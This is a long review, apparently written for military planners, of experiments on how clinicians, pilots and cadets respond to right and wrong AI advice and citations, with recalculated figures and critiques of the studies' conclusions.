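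The threshold of 1.3 is uncertain because the lower row of the table contains only 48 answers. A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals gives a range of 0.8 to 2.2. If making a right answer wrong does twice as much harm as correcting a wrong one does good, the threshold doubles to about 2.7.

Trusting a citation that seemed to support the AI was a reasonable policy in this experiment. CORA was right in 121 of the 144 cases in the left-hand column. Physicians who always switched to its answer would have gained 121 right answers and lost 23, a net gain of 98. The real physicians gained 93 and lost 15, a net gain of 78. A hospital that cares about average accuracy could reasonably encourage more deference here. An officer whose job is to catch the errors in a draft can't take the same view, because deferring to the AI means accepting its errors along with its correct answers.

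### Why a reference persuades people who don't open it

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) asked 303 people to put ten questions of their own to a chatbot and rate their trust in each answer. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants unknowingly received citations the researchers had taken at random from other people's questions.

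Participants trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, though valid citations increased trust more than random ones. Five citations did not increase trust more than one. Participants checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers, about 10%, and checking only required holding the mouse over the citation number to see a web address. When participants did check random citations, they trusted the answer about as much as an answer with no citations.

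Ding and colleagues explain this with a theory that trusting someone means no longer supervising them. A reference makes supervision possible, which reassures even readers who never check it. Readers may also assume that nobody would cite a source that doesn't support the claim. That is a fair assumption about a colleague, who would be embarrassed to be caught, but embarrassment doesn't deter a language model from citing the wrong page. Checking also takes time, which is usually wasted because most of a good model's claims are correct.

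This experiment measured non-experts' stated trust, not their decisions. It also can't fully explain the behaviour of the dermatology physicians, who had to rate every passage before continuing and so had presumably at least skimmed the sources that misled them.

Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage can cover the right disease and the right drug but lack the evidence that makes the answer correct. In an invented example, an AI recommends the antibiotic doxycycline for a pregnant patient with acne and cites a guideline that does recommend it for acne. The cited passage doesn't mention pregnancy, when doctors normally avoid the drug. Similarly, a draft plan could cite a genuine engineering manual for a bridge's load limit, although the manual describes the bridge as built, before an air strike damaged it.

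### The case for citations

Without a citation, a reader who doubts a claim has to search for evidence from scratch. The best evidence that citations help comes from Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025). In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, they varied whether responses included sources, which the dermatology experiment did not do. They gave 308 US adults difficult factual questions with two possible answers, along with responses from an invented language model that was wrong half the time. Each participant saw responses with and without an explanation, and with and without three clickable sources.

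| Response | Agreed when the model was right | Agreed when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree with the model more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones, avoiding the trade-off seen in the dermatology data. Sources helped less when the response also included an explanation, as most diagnoses and draft plans from a language model do. In those responses, sources reduced agreement with wrong answers by six percentage points, to 76.9%, barely below the rate for wrong answers with neither sources nor an explanation.

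Kim and colleagues found that 189 of their 308 participants never clicked on a source, and only 45 clicked on at least one in all four tasks that offered them. When the model was wrong, participants who clicked on its sources still gave the right answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not click. Those who clicked also spent about twice as long on the task. More careful people may be more likely to click, so the sources may explain only part of the difference in accuracy.

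Sources probably worked better here because all of them were real and most were accurate, so a participant who followed a link could find a fact that contradicted the model. CORA showed physicians the passages that the model had listed as the basis for its answer, and the researchers had asked the physicians not to consult anything else. A reader who can see only the evidence that a model selected is less likely to find evidence against the model's answer. Kim and colleagues warn that fake or irrelevant sources might make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

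Contradictions within an explanation were another useful clue. In one response, the model wrote that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained a contradiction, so those three questions may have been easier for other reasons. Officers could also miss a contradiction in a long operation order, where two incompatible figures may be many pages apart.

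Chanda and colleagues propose testing whether citations themselves mislead experts by pairing right and wrong answers with sources that prove the answer, sources that only share its topic, sources that contradict it, or no sources. They also suggest designs that show whether a source proves the answer or only shares its topic, and that require an explicit check before a physician changes an answer. A staff could try a simple version by asking the reviewer to copy out the sentence in the source that proves each critical claim. For the damaged bridge, the reviewer would find a load limit in the manual but no sentence about the bridge's present condition.

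## Wrong advice about treatments and flight routes

Most of the experiments so far asked clinicians what was wrong with a patient. A staff reviewing a course of action has to decide what to do, which is more like choosing a treatment. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study from Ankara published in October 2026, tested both kinds of judgment on the same cases. Twenty radiology residents read 15 written breast-imaging cases that ChatGPT had drafted and two radiologists had checked. The residents graded each case on the BI-RADS scale and chose annual screening, short-term follow-up, more imaging or a biopsy as the next step.

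Each case came with an AI estimate of the cancer risk and a statement interpreting it. For every case, the researchers prepared a right and a wrong estimate at least 33 percentage points apart, and each resident saw only one of them. Half of the residents were in their first three years of training. The rest were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a rotation in breast imaging.

| Residents | Judgment | Correct with right estimate | Correct with wrong estimate | Fall in points |
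|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-stage (10) | BI-RADS grade | 57.3% | 38.7% | 18.7 |
| Early-stage (10) | Next step | 77.3% | 45.3% | 32.0 |
| Advanced (10) | BI-RADS grade | 88.0% | 85.3% | 2.7 |
| Advanced (10) | Next step | 90.7% | 89.3% | 1.3 |
| All (20) | BI-RADS grade | 72.7% | 62.0% | 10.7 |
| All (20) | Next step | 84.0% | 67.3% | 16.7 |

The early-stage residents did worst when a low estimate made a cancer look harmless. They chose the right next step for 92% of malignant cases when the estimate was correct and 48% when it was incorrect. The advanced residents hardly changed their answers, and they recognised the incorrect estimates. Their median confidence in the AI, on a five-point scale, was 5 when it was correct and 1 when it was incorrect, while the early-stage residents' was 4 and 3. But the planted errors were large, so the advanced residents might have done less well with an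 estimate only ten points off.

Nobody answered without an AI estimate, but the simple model applied earlier to the mammogram readers would put the early-stage residents' unaided accuracy on the next step at about 67%. If so, right estimates raised their accuracy by 11 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by 21.

### Whether decisions yield more easily than grades

The Ankara researchers argue that trainees often keep their own view when grading a case but follow the AI when deciding what to do. Their main evidence is that residents who had graded a case correctly despite a wrong AI estimate still chose the next step that fitted the estimate 19.4% of the time. The opposite combination, a wrong grade with the right next step, occurred in only 4.3% of evaluations. If planners behave similarly, an officer could assess a situation correctly and still approve the wrong plan.

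Those percentages conflict with the study's totals. Residents gave 150 answers after wrong estimates, of which 93 had the correct grade and 101 had the correct next step. If 18 of the 93 correct grades (19.4%) came with a wrong next step, the other 75 came with a correct one. The remaining 26 correct next steps must then have come with a wrong grade, which is 17% of the 150 answers. The results for malignant cases also rule out the lower figure. Early-stage residents graded 4 of 25 correctly but chose the correct next step for 12, and advanced residents graded 19 correctly but chose the correct next step for 24. So at least 13 answers from these two groups, or 8.7% of all 150, combined a wrong grade with a correct next step. Either the table or the published comparison must contain a mistake.

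Wrong estimates lowered accuracy by 16.7 points for next steps (95% confidence interval 6.9 to 26.5) and 10.7 points for grades (−0.2 to 21.6). Only the first fall was statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the two falls differ significantly, and their confidence intervals mostly overlap. The scoring also differed, because the researchers merged the five BI-RADS grades into three groups, while residents chose among four next steps.

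There are still reasons to think that AI advice might sway decisions more easily. A resident who grades a lump as harmless may order a biopsy after seeing a high risk estimate, because missing a cancer is worse than doing an unnecessary biopsy. The resident may still be thinking independently. But caution can't explain the largest fall, which occurred when the AI understated the risk of a cancer. To test the claim properly, researchers would have to record each resident's grade and next step before showing the estimate, then compare how often the grades and the next steps changed.

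The study used written cases, which makes it less useful for predicting how radiologists read images but makes the task more like reviewing a plan. The residents had the findings in words and only had to judge what followed from them. But they answered an anonymous online form unsupervised, so some may have looked things up. Two radiologists set the correct answers by agreement, without using biopsies or later outcomes.

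### Drug doses in intensive care

Doctors treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure, but nobody knows the best dose for an individual patient. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe both for 16 patients described on a screen. For some patients, the doctors had no advice. For others, they saw the doses that colleagues had chosen, an AI's suggested doses, or the AI's doses with a list of the patient data that had most influenced those doses.

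Doctors who saw the AI's suggestion chose fluid doses that differed from those of doctors without advice by an average of 90 ml an hour. Adding an explanation did not clearly change this (85 ml). For doctors who saw colleagues' doses, the difference was 70 ml, which was not statistically significant. These averages ignore direction, so even two groups of doctors without advice would differ somewhat. The AI and the colleagues also recommended different doses, so their influence can't be compared fairly. Neither the doctors' attitude to AI nor their years of experience predicted much about how closely they followed the AI.

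Unlike that experiment, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) classified some of the advice as wrong. It used a simulated ward with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and an experimenter playing the nurse. Each of 38 doctors examined six patients and prescribed doses, then saw an AI recommendation and prescribed again. The researchers had invented all the recommendations, of which four were safe and two were dangerous overdoses or underdoses. Finally, each doctor said whether they would stop the AI's dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

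The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe doses and 29% of the safe ones. The abstract gives a rejection rate of 92% for unsafe advice, but that includes doctors who only asked for a senior opinion without stopping the dose. Junior doctors stopped 79% of the unsafe doses and senior doctors stopped 83%, a difference that could be due to chance. Juniors asked for a second opinion 70% of the time, against 28% for seniors. Asking had no downside in the simulation, but on a real night shift they might have to wake someone.

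An 83% rejection rate is much better than most of the results from image reading. The doctors had examined the patient and committed to a dose before they saw the advice, and they had no time limit. The researchers had also told them that nobody had yet tested the system prospectively on patients. Perhaps most important, the unsafe doses were extreme, which Festor and colleagues acknowledge may have inflated the rejection rate. A doctor can tell that a dose is far too high without working out the ideal one, much as a planner can reject a route through a minefield without knowing the best route.

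Advice that doctors rejected could still influence what they prescribed. Vasopressor doses moved by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice. Unsafe recommendations were further from what doctors would normally give, so giving them even a little weight could change the dose a lot. The weight doctors gave the advice did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations. If doctors had treated unsafe doses as worthless, the weight they gave them should have been close to zero.

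By a rough calculation, doctors gave unsafe vasopressor advice a weight of about one-fifth. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), which covers 19 of the same doctors, final doses were on average 0.30 away from the unsafe recommendation. If doctors moved 0.08 towards the recommendation and ended 0.30 short of it, they covered 21% of the original 0.38 gap. This is only an indication, because it mixes averages from two overlapping groups and assumes that every change was towards the advice.

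The doctors who changed their doses most after unsafe advice tended to ask for a second opinion, so a senior colleague might have caught many of the worst changes. The colleague would need to see the first prescription as well as the final one, because a dose that has moved part of the way towards a dangerous recommendation can look reasonable on its own.

Another person at the bedside could also make things worse. In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to change the doctor's decision about stopping the dose. Two junior doctors who had meant to stop it let it go ahead. Two out of 38 is too few to estimate how often this would happen in a hospital, and the nurse was a stranger with no authority over the doctors. A senior officer who likes a draft would probably have more influence on a captain.

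The doctors looked at the AI's screen more when its advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations against 704 when it was safe. They looked only slightly more at each type of explanation (94 fixations against 75). That difference wasn't statistically significant, though the sample was too small to rule out a real increase. The doctors also didn't return noticeably more often to the chart or the monitor. They may have noticed that the dose was wrong without needing to find out why.

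### Choosing an antidepressant

*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) used wrong recommendations that were less extreme. In the study, 220 US clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, read written cases of depression and picked a drug for each. Each clinician saw five cases without advice and 12 with a simulated recommendation, in random order. Four of the 12 recommendations were wrong. For example, the top recommendation for a patient with hypertensive heart disease could be venlafaxine, an antidepressant that is a poorer choice for such a patient according to guidelines.

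Five specialists had rated 24 antidepressants for every patient, giving 1 for a best choice, 0.5 for a fair one and 0 for a poor one. The clinicians' average scores were:

| Advice | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.357 |
| Correct recommendation | 0.384 |
| Wrong recommendation | 0.299 |
| Wrong recommendation with the patient features behind it | 0.262 |

Wrong recommendations lowered the score significantly, while correct ones had no significant effect. The screen listed five drugs, and the researchers had replaced only the first, so reasonable alternatives were still visible. Showing several options therefore didn't fully protect clinicians from a bad one at the top.

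The simulated system would have scored 0.667 by itself, but clinicians with its advice averaged 0.356, almost the same as they scored alone. The gains from correct advice and the losses from wrong advice happened to cancel out because one recommendation in three was wrong. If these averages are right, the system would have to be wrong less than about 32% of the time to help clinicians, but that threshold is uncertain because the gain from correct advice was so small.

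Clinicians scored lowest when they saw a wrong recommendation with an explanation listing the relevant patient features. Those who saw a wrong recommendation with no explanation scored 0.298, but the difference was not significant, so this doesn't establish that the explanation did extra harm. Clinicians' confidence in their choices barely changed in any condition.

One result raises doubts about the data. Clinicians who claimed to be "extremely familiar" with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% among those with no familiarity. Random picks from the 24 drugs would match the recommendation about 4% of the time. The more familiar clinicians also scored lower. Jacobs and colleagues suggest that experience with machine learning may make clinicians less willing to use its advice. But the researchers recruited online over two days and paid each participant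 with a $20 gift card, so some may have clicked through without reading. Careless answers would hide part of the effect of advice, so attentive clinicians may have responded more strongly than the averages show.

### Flight routes with and without a proposed plan

Drug choices still involve only one or two decisions. A flight route is closer to a military plan because the pilot must put together a series of steps and balance safety against time and fuel. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) asked 30 airline pilots to reroute flights around bad weather. The pilots averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying and thought aloud as they worked.

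The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions of a planning tool. In the first, the pilot sketched a route from point to point on a map, and the computer calculated fuel and arrival time. The second could also propose a route if the pilot asked for one and set limits on turbulence and rain. The third proposed a route automatically at the start, and the pilot could still request others or sketch them. All the pilots worked on the same four cases in the same order. The table gives the number of pilots out of ten for the first three cases:

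| Case and behaviour | Sketching only | Proposal on request | Automatic proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: chose the computer's route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Case 1: planned routes in more than one direction | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Case 2: chose the faster northern route | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Case 3: chose the computer's poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Case 3: planned routes in more than one direction | 5 | 3 | 9 |

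In the first case, every pilot went north of the storm, but six of the ten who sketched their own route stayed further from it than the computer's route did. Layton and colleagues traced this to how the pilots built their plans. A pilot sketching one leg at a time reached a point where he had to either turn towards the destination or continue around the storm. To choose, he zoomed in, saw how close the shorter leg came to the storm, and thought about what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most pilots with a computer-generated route looked at it on the national map and decided it was fine. They had the same weather data, but their task didn't require them to examine that point.

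All the routes in that case were acceptable. In the second case, the computer's proposal helped. Four of the sketching pilots went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used 3% more fuel. Three of the sketching pilots had not checked the winds and so missed the strong headwinds on that side.

### How pilots came to accept a poor route

The researchers chose the third case because the computer's proposal was bad. The program treated the forecast as certain, so it suggested an eastern route through a gap that could easily have closed between two severe thunderstorms. Four of the ten pilots who automatically received this route chose it, compared with one of the ten who sketched their own routes.

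Nine of the ten pilots with the automatic proposal planned alternatives in detail, more than in either of the other groups. Several worked out a western route, saw moderate turbulence forecast on its last third, and rejected it for that reason alone. They found no other option and returned to the eastern route without thinking much about what would happen if the two storms grew. One said afterwards that he preferred the western route to the one he had chosen.

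An early proposal can therefore cause two problems. In the first case the pilots looked at fewer alternatives, while in the third they looked at more but judged them unfairly. Requiring a staff to consider other courses of action would address only the first problem. To address the second, the staff would have to test the proposed plan and the alternatives in the same way, including by asking what would happen to each if the forecast or the intelligence were wrong.

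Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, describe keeping a person "in the loop" as the usual safeguard against tools that fail in situations their designers didn't foresee. The third case shows the limits of that safeguard, since all the pilots were in the loop and had the information they needed to reject the route. More human involvement didn't fully solve the problem either. One pilot who sketched his own route arrived at the same eastern route because he chose each leg separately and never compared the whole route with a western one. Another flew all the way around the storm and used 24% more fuel than a reasonable western route required.

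The experiment provides better evidence about how the pilots reasoned than about how often a bad proposal misleads them. Four of the ten pilots who saw the automatic suggestion chose the poor plan, compared with one of the ten who saw no proposal, and with groups this small the difference could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.30 on an exact test). Layton and colleagues write that the design of a system could induce 40% of pilots to select a poor plan, but given the one pilot who chose it without a proposal, the suggestion accounts for at most 30 percentage points. Only one of the four cases included a poor proposal, and a different storm might have produced a different result. The evidence is stronger for the differences in the first case, in how many alternatives pilots explored and which route they chose.

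The fourth case had no single right answer. A northern route past an isolated storm saved three minutes and about 2% of the fuel, but the storm was moving in that direction. Ten of the 30 pilots took the southern route for extra safety. The computer's proposal made no clear difference to the pilots' choices, perhaps because there were fewer routes to consider. Layton and colleagues conclude that people need to be able to build their own plans even when a computer offers one, because they may reasonably weigh the same risks differently.

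The researchers also suggest that the computer could show the best route on each side of a storm instead of proposing a single route. Pilots would then have to look at the weather to choose between them, and might notice the danger in the eastern gap. The experiment did not test this, and they warn that pilots might focus on the routes shown and miss a better one that the computer left out.

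## When AI advice helped and when correct advice went unused

Most of the experiments so far tested whether people accept wrong advice. Rejecting correct advice also reduces accuracy, and clinicians do it often. Even the dermatology physicians who gained almost 12 points from CORA left more than a third of its useful corrections unused.

### Chest X-rays with an AI's probabilities

For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first circulated in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays and estimate the probability of each abnormality. The radiologists saw some X-rays with no other information and others with the patient's clinical history, an AI's probability estimates, or both. The researchers planted no errors in the AI's output. They told the radiologists how accurate the AI had been in earlier research and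 showed them its output for 50 example patients.

Five experienced chest radiologists set the correct answers. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants, so most of them would have done better by copying it. When participants saw the AI's probabilities, the average gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%, but their accuracy did not improve. Seeing the clinical history, however, reduced their average error by 4%. The AI had no access to that history, so the participants had useful information to add to its output.

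To find out why the AI didn't help, the researchers estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source. They worked in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that an abnormality is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

final log-odds = 0.88 × own log-odds + 0.26 × AI evidence.

The AI evidence is the logarithm of the factor by which the AI's output should multiply the odds. A radiologist who made full use of both their own reading and the AI evidence would give each a weight of 1. Suppose the radiologist's own reading suggests a probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's output should multiply those odds by nine. The correct probability is then 69%, or odds of 9 to 4, but a radiologist with the estimated weights would say 34%.

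This is the basis for the conclusion that radiologists underweight AI. In two other versions of the model, the weight on the AI is 0.25 and 0.53, both far below the weight on the radiologists' own reading, so the conclusion doesn't depend on which version is right.

The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although the AI had analysed the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have an abnormality and the AI gives this patient a probability of 30%. Taken alone, that prediction almost quadruples the odds of an abnormality. But a radiologist who has already noticed a faint shadow and dismissed it learns little from an AI that may be reacting to the same shadow. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, seeing it raised the radiologists' estimates on average, whereas a correct calculation would have lowered them.

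The AI improved readings when it was confident that an abnormality was absent and worsened them when it was uncertain. In the quarter of readings where treating the AI as independent evidence should have been safe, the average error fell by 9.5 percentage points. In the rest it rose by 3 to 4 points, which cancelled the gain. So people can give an AI too little weight on average and still be misled by it in many individual cases.

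Agarwal and colleagues suggest dividing the cases between radiologists and AI instead of giving radiologists AI advice on all of them. For one common abnormality, they calculate that if missing the disease is serious enough, about half of the cases should go to the AI alone and most of the others to a radiologist without AI. This assumes that radiologists would keep using AI as they did in the experiment, where they had only a short introduction to the system. The researchers measured accuracy as agreement with a panel of experts, but the main results held when they set the correct answers in other ways.

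Two of the same researchers co-wrote *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), which found a similar pattern in an online fact-checking experiment. Participants gave AI predictions too little weight, largely because they were overconfident in their own judgment, yet they also put less effort into checking when the AI was confident.

### What physicians left unused in language models

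In late 2023, Goh and colleagues ran an early trial of GPT-4 in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six vignettes. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% with conventional resources alone, an adjusted difference of 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 by itself scored 92%, according to Sánchez. Goh and colleagues estimated that it scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it, with a wide interval of 2 to 30.

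The trial can't show that physicians saw better answers and rejected them, because the researchers tested the model alone separately, and a physician who asked it a narrower question would have received a different answer. The scoring also gave credit for listing findings for and against each diagnosis and for proposing next steps. A model may list more of these than a physician short of time without diagnosing the patient more accurately. The physicians probably did leave useful advice unused, though perhaps less than the 16 points suggest.

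Sánchez calls this the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning, but he selected studies purposively and did not try to find them all. The earlier trial in Pakistan also tested open-ended diagnostic reasoning and found a gain of 27.5 points.

*Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) also reports gains, though not from a randomised trial. The study tested PULSE, a language model that searches the medical literature, on 82 difficult cases of rare hormonal disease. PULSE's first-choice diagnosis was right in 57% of cases, compared with 35% for junior specialists and 23% for residents working alone. Five junior specialists who diagnosed each case and then reviewed PULSE's output were right in 48% to 56% of cases. Another three junior specialists and three residents, who had the output from the start,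 were right in 45% to 62%.

PULSE was right in 47 of the 82 cases. The published percentages imply that, in those 47 cases, each physician who made a diagnosis before seeing PULSE's output still gave 4 to 10 wrong final answers, and each physician who had the output from the start gave 6 to 20.

Physicians who gave their own diagnosis first ended up agreeing with the AI more closely than the others did, perhaps because reviewing its output was a separate step that prompted them to reconsider. But the study had 11 physicians, and the two groups differed in experience, so the difference in agreement could have other causes. The paper also reports that those who diagnosed first corrected 35% to 47% of their initial mistakes, but this isn't their relative AI reliance, because PULSE was also wrong in some of those cases.

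### Breast screening in Sweden

The strongest evidence of benefit comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), which randomised about 106,000 women in Sweden's national screening programme. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Two radiologists read every mammogram in the control group. In the other group, an AI first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists then read the mammograms with the top score, roughly one in ten, and one radiologist read the rest.

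The table combines their results with data on interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due. The interval cancer data come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

| Outcome | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
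| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists using AI in breast cancer screening found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and the rate of false alarms was almost the same. Interval cancers fell by 12%, but this could be due to chance, because the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The interval does rule out an increase of more than 20%, the most the researchers had decided in advance to accept. Lund University therefore went further than the evidence when it announced "fewer missed cancer cases" in *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Lung cancer screening and other programmes would need their own trials.

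The rates in the table correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Without AI, many of the extra cancers might have gone unnoticed until the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found that most of the extra invasive cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes, and that low-grade early cancers did not increase, which makes overdiagnosis a less likely explanation for most of them. But as Sánchez points out, the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths.

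Randomised trials of colonoscopy have also found large gains. In two that Sánchez reviews, software marked possible growths on the screen during the examination. The share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, rose from 40.4% to 54.8% in one trial and from 20.3% to 29.1% in the other. This advice is unusually easy to check because the doctor can immediately look at the marked spot again. Sánchez also cites a study in which doctors' detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI came into routine use. Because the study was a before-and-after comparison, other changes may have contributed to the fall.

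### How large benefits and large harms can both be real

A field trial measures the total effect of an AI that is usually right, whereas planted-error experiments measure what happens when the AI is wrong. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*, a retrospective study of Norwegian data, gives some idea of how often the MASAI software errs. It found that the version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected.

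If the same was true in Sweden, about 34 of the control group's 262 cancers would have had a lower score. In the experiment by Taib and colleagues, the median reader's sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when a mark was missing. If a lower score did as much harm, radiologists would have missed about 15 of those 34 cancers because of the AI. The AI group found 76 more cancers overall, so a loss of 15 could easily have gone unnoticed in the total.

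This only shows that the two results are compatible. Nobody knows how many cancers the MASAI radiologists missed because of a low score. Some mammograms below the top score still carried marks, which would reduce the harm, but they also had only one reader, which could increase it. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* quotes the trial's leader, Kristina Lång, as saying her team is running the AI on the control group's mammograms too. Comparing cancers with similar scores in the two groups could show whether radiologists miss more of them when they see a low score.

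The AI's role in the workflow also matters. MASAI used the score to decide where a second radiologist was needed, so part of the benefit may not have depended on anyone believing the AI's assessment of a particular breast. About 5,300 women in the AI group had the top score, but radiologists recalled only 1,110 women from the whole group, so they must have cleared at least 4,000 women with the top score. A high score mostly meant that the mammogram deserved another look, whereas the sham AI in Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment proposed a specific answer.

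The Swedish radiologists could see the score from the start, but they were told to turn on the AI's marks only after reading the mammogram themselves. They also had to recall women in the top 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, which gave them less discretion to ignore a correct warning. An interim report by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, adds that only radiologists with more than two years' experience in breast imaging could read alone. The trial tested these rules together, so it can't show which of them mattered.

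*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had found anything suspicious. A low score therefore could not make the two radiologists less careful, and they could not dismiss a high score by themselves. The people at the meeting could still give the AI too much or too little weight.

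## What has been tested with officers and cadets

Researchers have studied wrong machine advice far less in armed forces than in hospitals. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, describe their experiment at the US Military Academy at West Point as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The cadets identified aircraft alone, so the experiment did not test how a staff reviews a plan. Armed forces have tried AI in planning exercises, but those trials mostly measured how fast the AI worked or how good its plans were, not whether officers caught its mistakes.

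### Cadets identifying aircraft

In May 2025, 236 cadets took part for a small amount of course credit. They looked at pictures of aircraft and decided from the shape of the wings and tail whether each one was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, they had five easier rounds and five harder ones, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, a cadet answered, then saw a recommendation and could change the answer. The recommendation came from either an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst. Cadets also read that this source either had completed extensive testing or was still undergoing it. The source, its testing status and the correctness of the advice varied at random.

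The comparison group had done the same task in a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. From that survey, Kahn and colleagues selected the 702 respondents who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds correct | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer after advice from AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Changed answer after advice from a human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |
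| Changed answer when the source was well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer when the source was still under testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

Cadets changed their answers about half as often as the public did. Whether the advice came from an AI or a person made no significant difference to either group, which agrees with what Gaube and colleagues found among physicians reading chest X-rays. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the source was well tested. Favoring well-tested sources is sensible, although in this experiment they were wrong just as often as the others.

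The exact switching rates are uncertain. The paper's summary tables give the share of changed answers as 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, roughly double the rates in its text, without explaining the difference. Cadets switched less often than the public in both sets of figures.

### How often the cadets followed wrong advice

Kahn and colleagues counted errors only in the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could check every feature of the aircraft against a guide. Cadets changed a right answer to a wrong one in 20 of 516 of these rounds (3.9%), and the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). The AI's advice was wrong in only about half of these rounds. When it was wrong, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%. These rates are close to the 8.3% and 18.2% that the researchers' statistical model predicts.

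Both rates are lower than in most of the clinical experiments, probably because participants could check the answer feature by feature, much as the neuroradiologists in the aneurysm study could check a marked vessel.

The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%. It concludes that people were more likely to discount good advice than to accept bad advice, but the counts don't seem to support this. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds and received AI advice in about 44% of them, so there should be about 520 rounds with advice. The paper's count of 516 must therefore include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. The AI was right in about 258 of the 516, and cadets kept their first answer in 229. Most of those first answers were probably right already, so the cadets had nothing to change, but the researchers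 appear to have counted them as rejecting the AI.

The published counts therefore aren't enough to calculate the cadets' relative AI reliance. If first answers were right as often as in the practice rounds, relative self-reliance was about 0.90 for cadets and 0.65 for the public.

Being a West Point cadet was the only factor in the statistical model that predicted whether someone would follow wrong advice. Knowledge of AI, trust in AI, accuracy in the practice rounds, age and sex did not predict it. This fits poorly with the researchers' favoured explanation that military education and experience with AI made the cadets more careful. If familiarity with AI protected people, those with more of it should also have made fewer errors within each group.

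The cadets may have resisted wrong advice because they were better at the task. The public got 52% of the practice rounds right, barely more than by guessing, and someone who is guessing has no reason to defend a first answer. The statistical model adjusts for practice accuracy, but it includes rounds in which a participant's first answer was wrong and already matched the AI's. Skilled participants start with more right answers, so they have more chances to switch to a wrong one, which could hide the benefit of skill. The two groups also took the survey three years apart, and the cadets came from a single American academy, while the public came from nine countries.

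Defense One's headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), overstates the study's findings, because nobody compared trained cadets with untrained ones. In the article, Horowitz says the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

Every cadet answered before seeing the advice, so the experiment can't show whether an AI's answer would have anchored a cadet who saw it first. It didn't test errors of omission either, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge.

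### Air Force trials of AI-written courses of action

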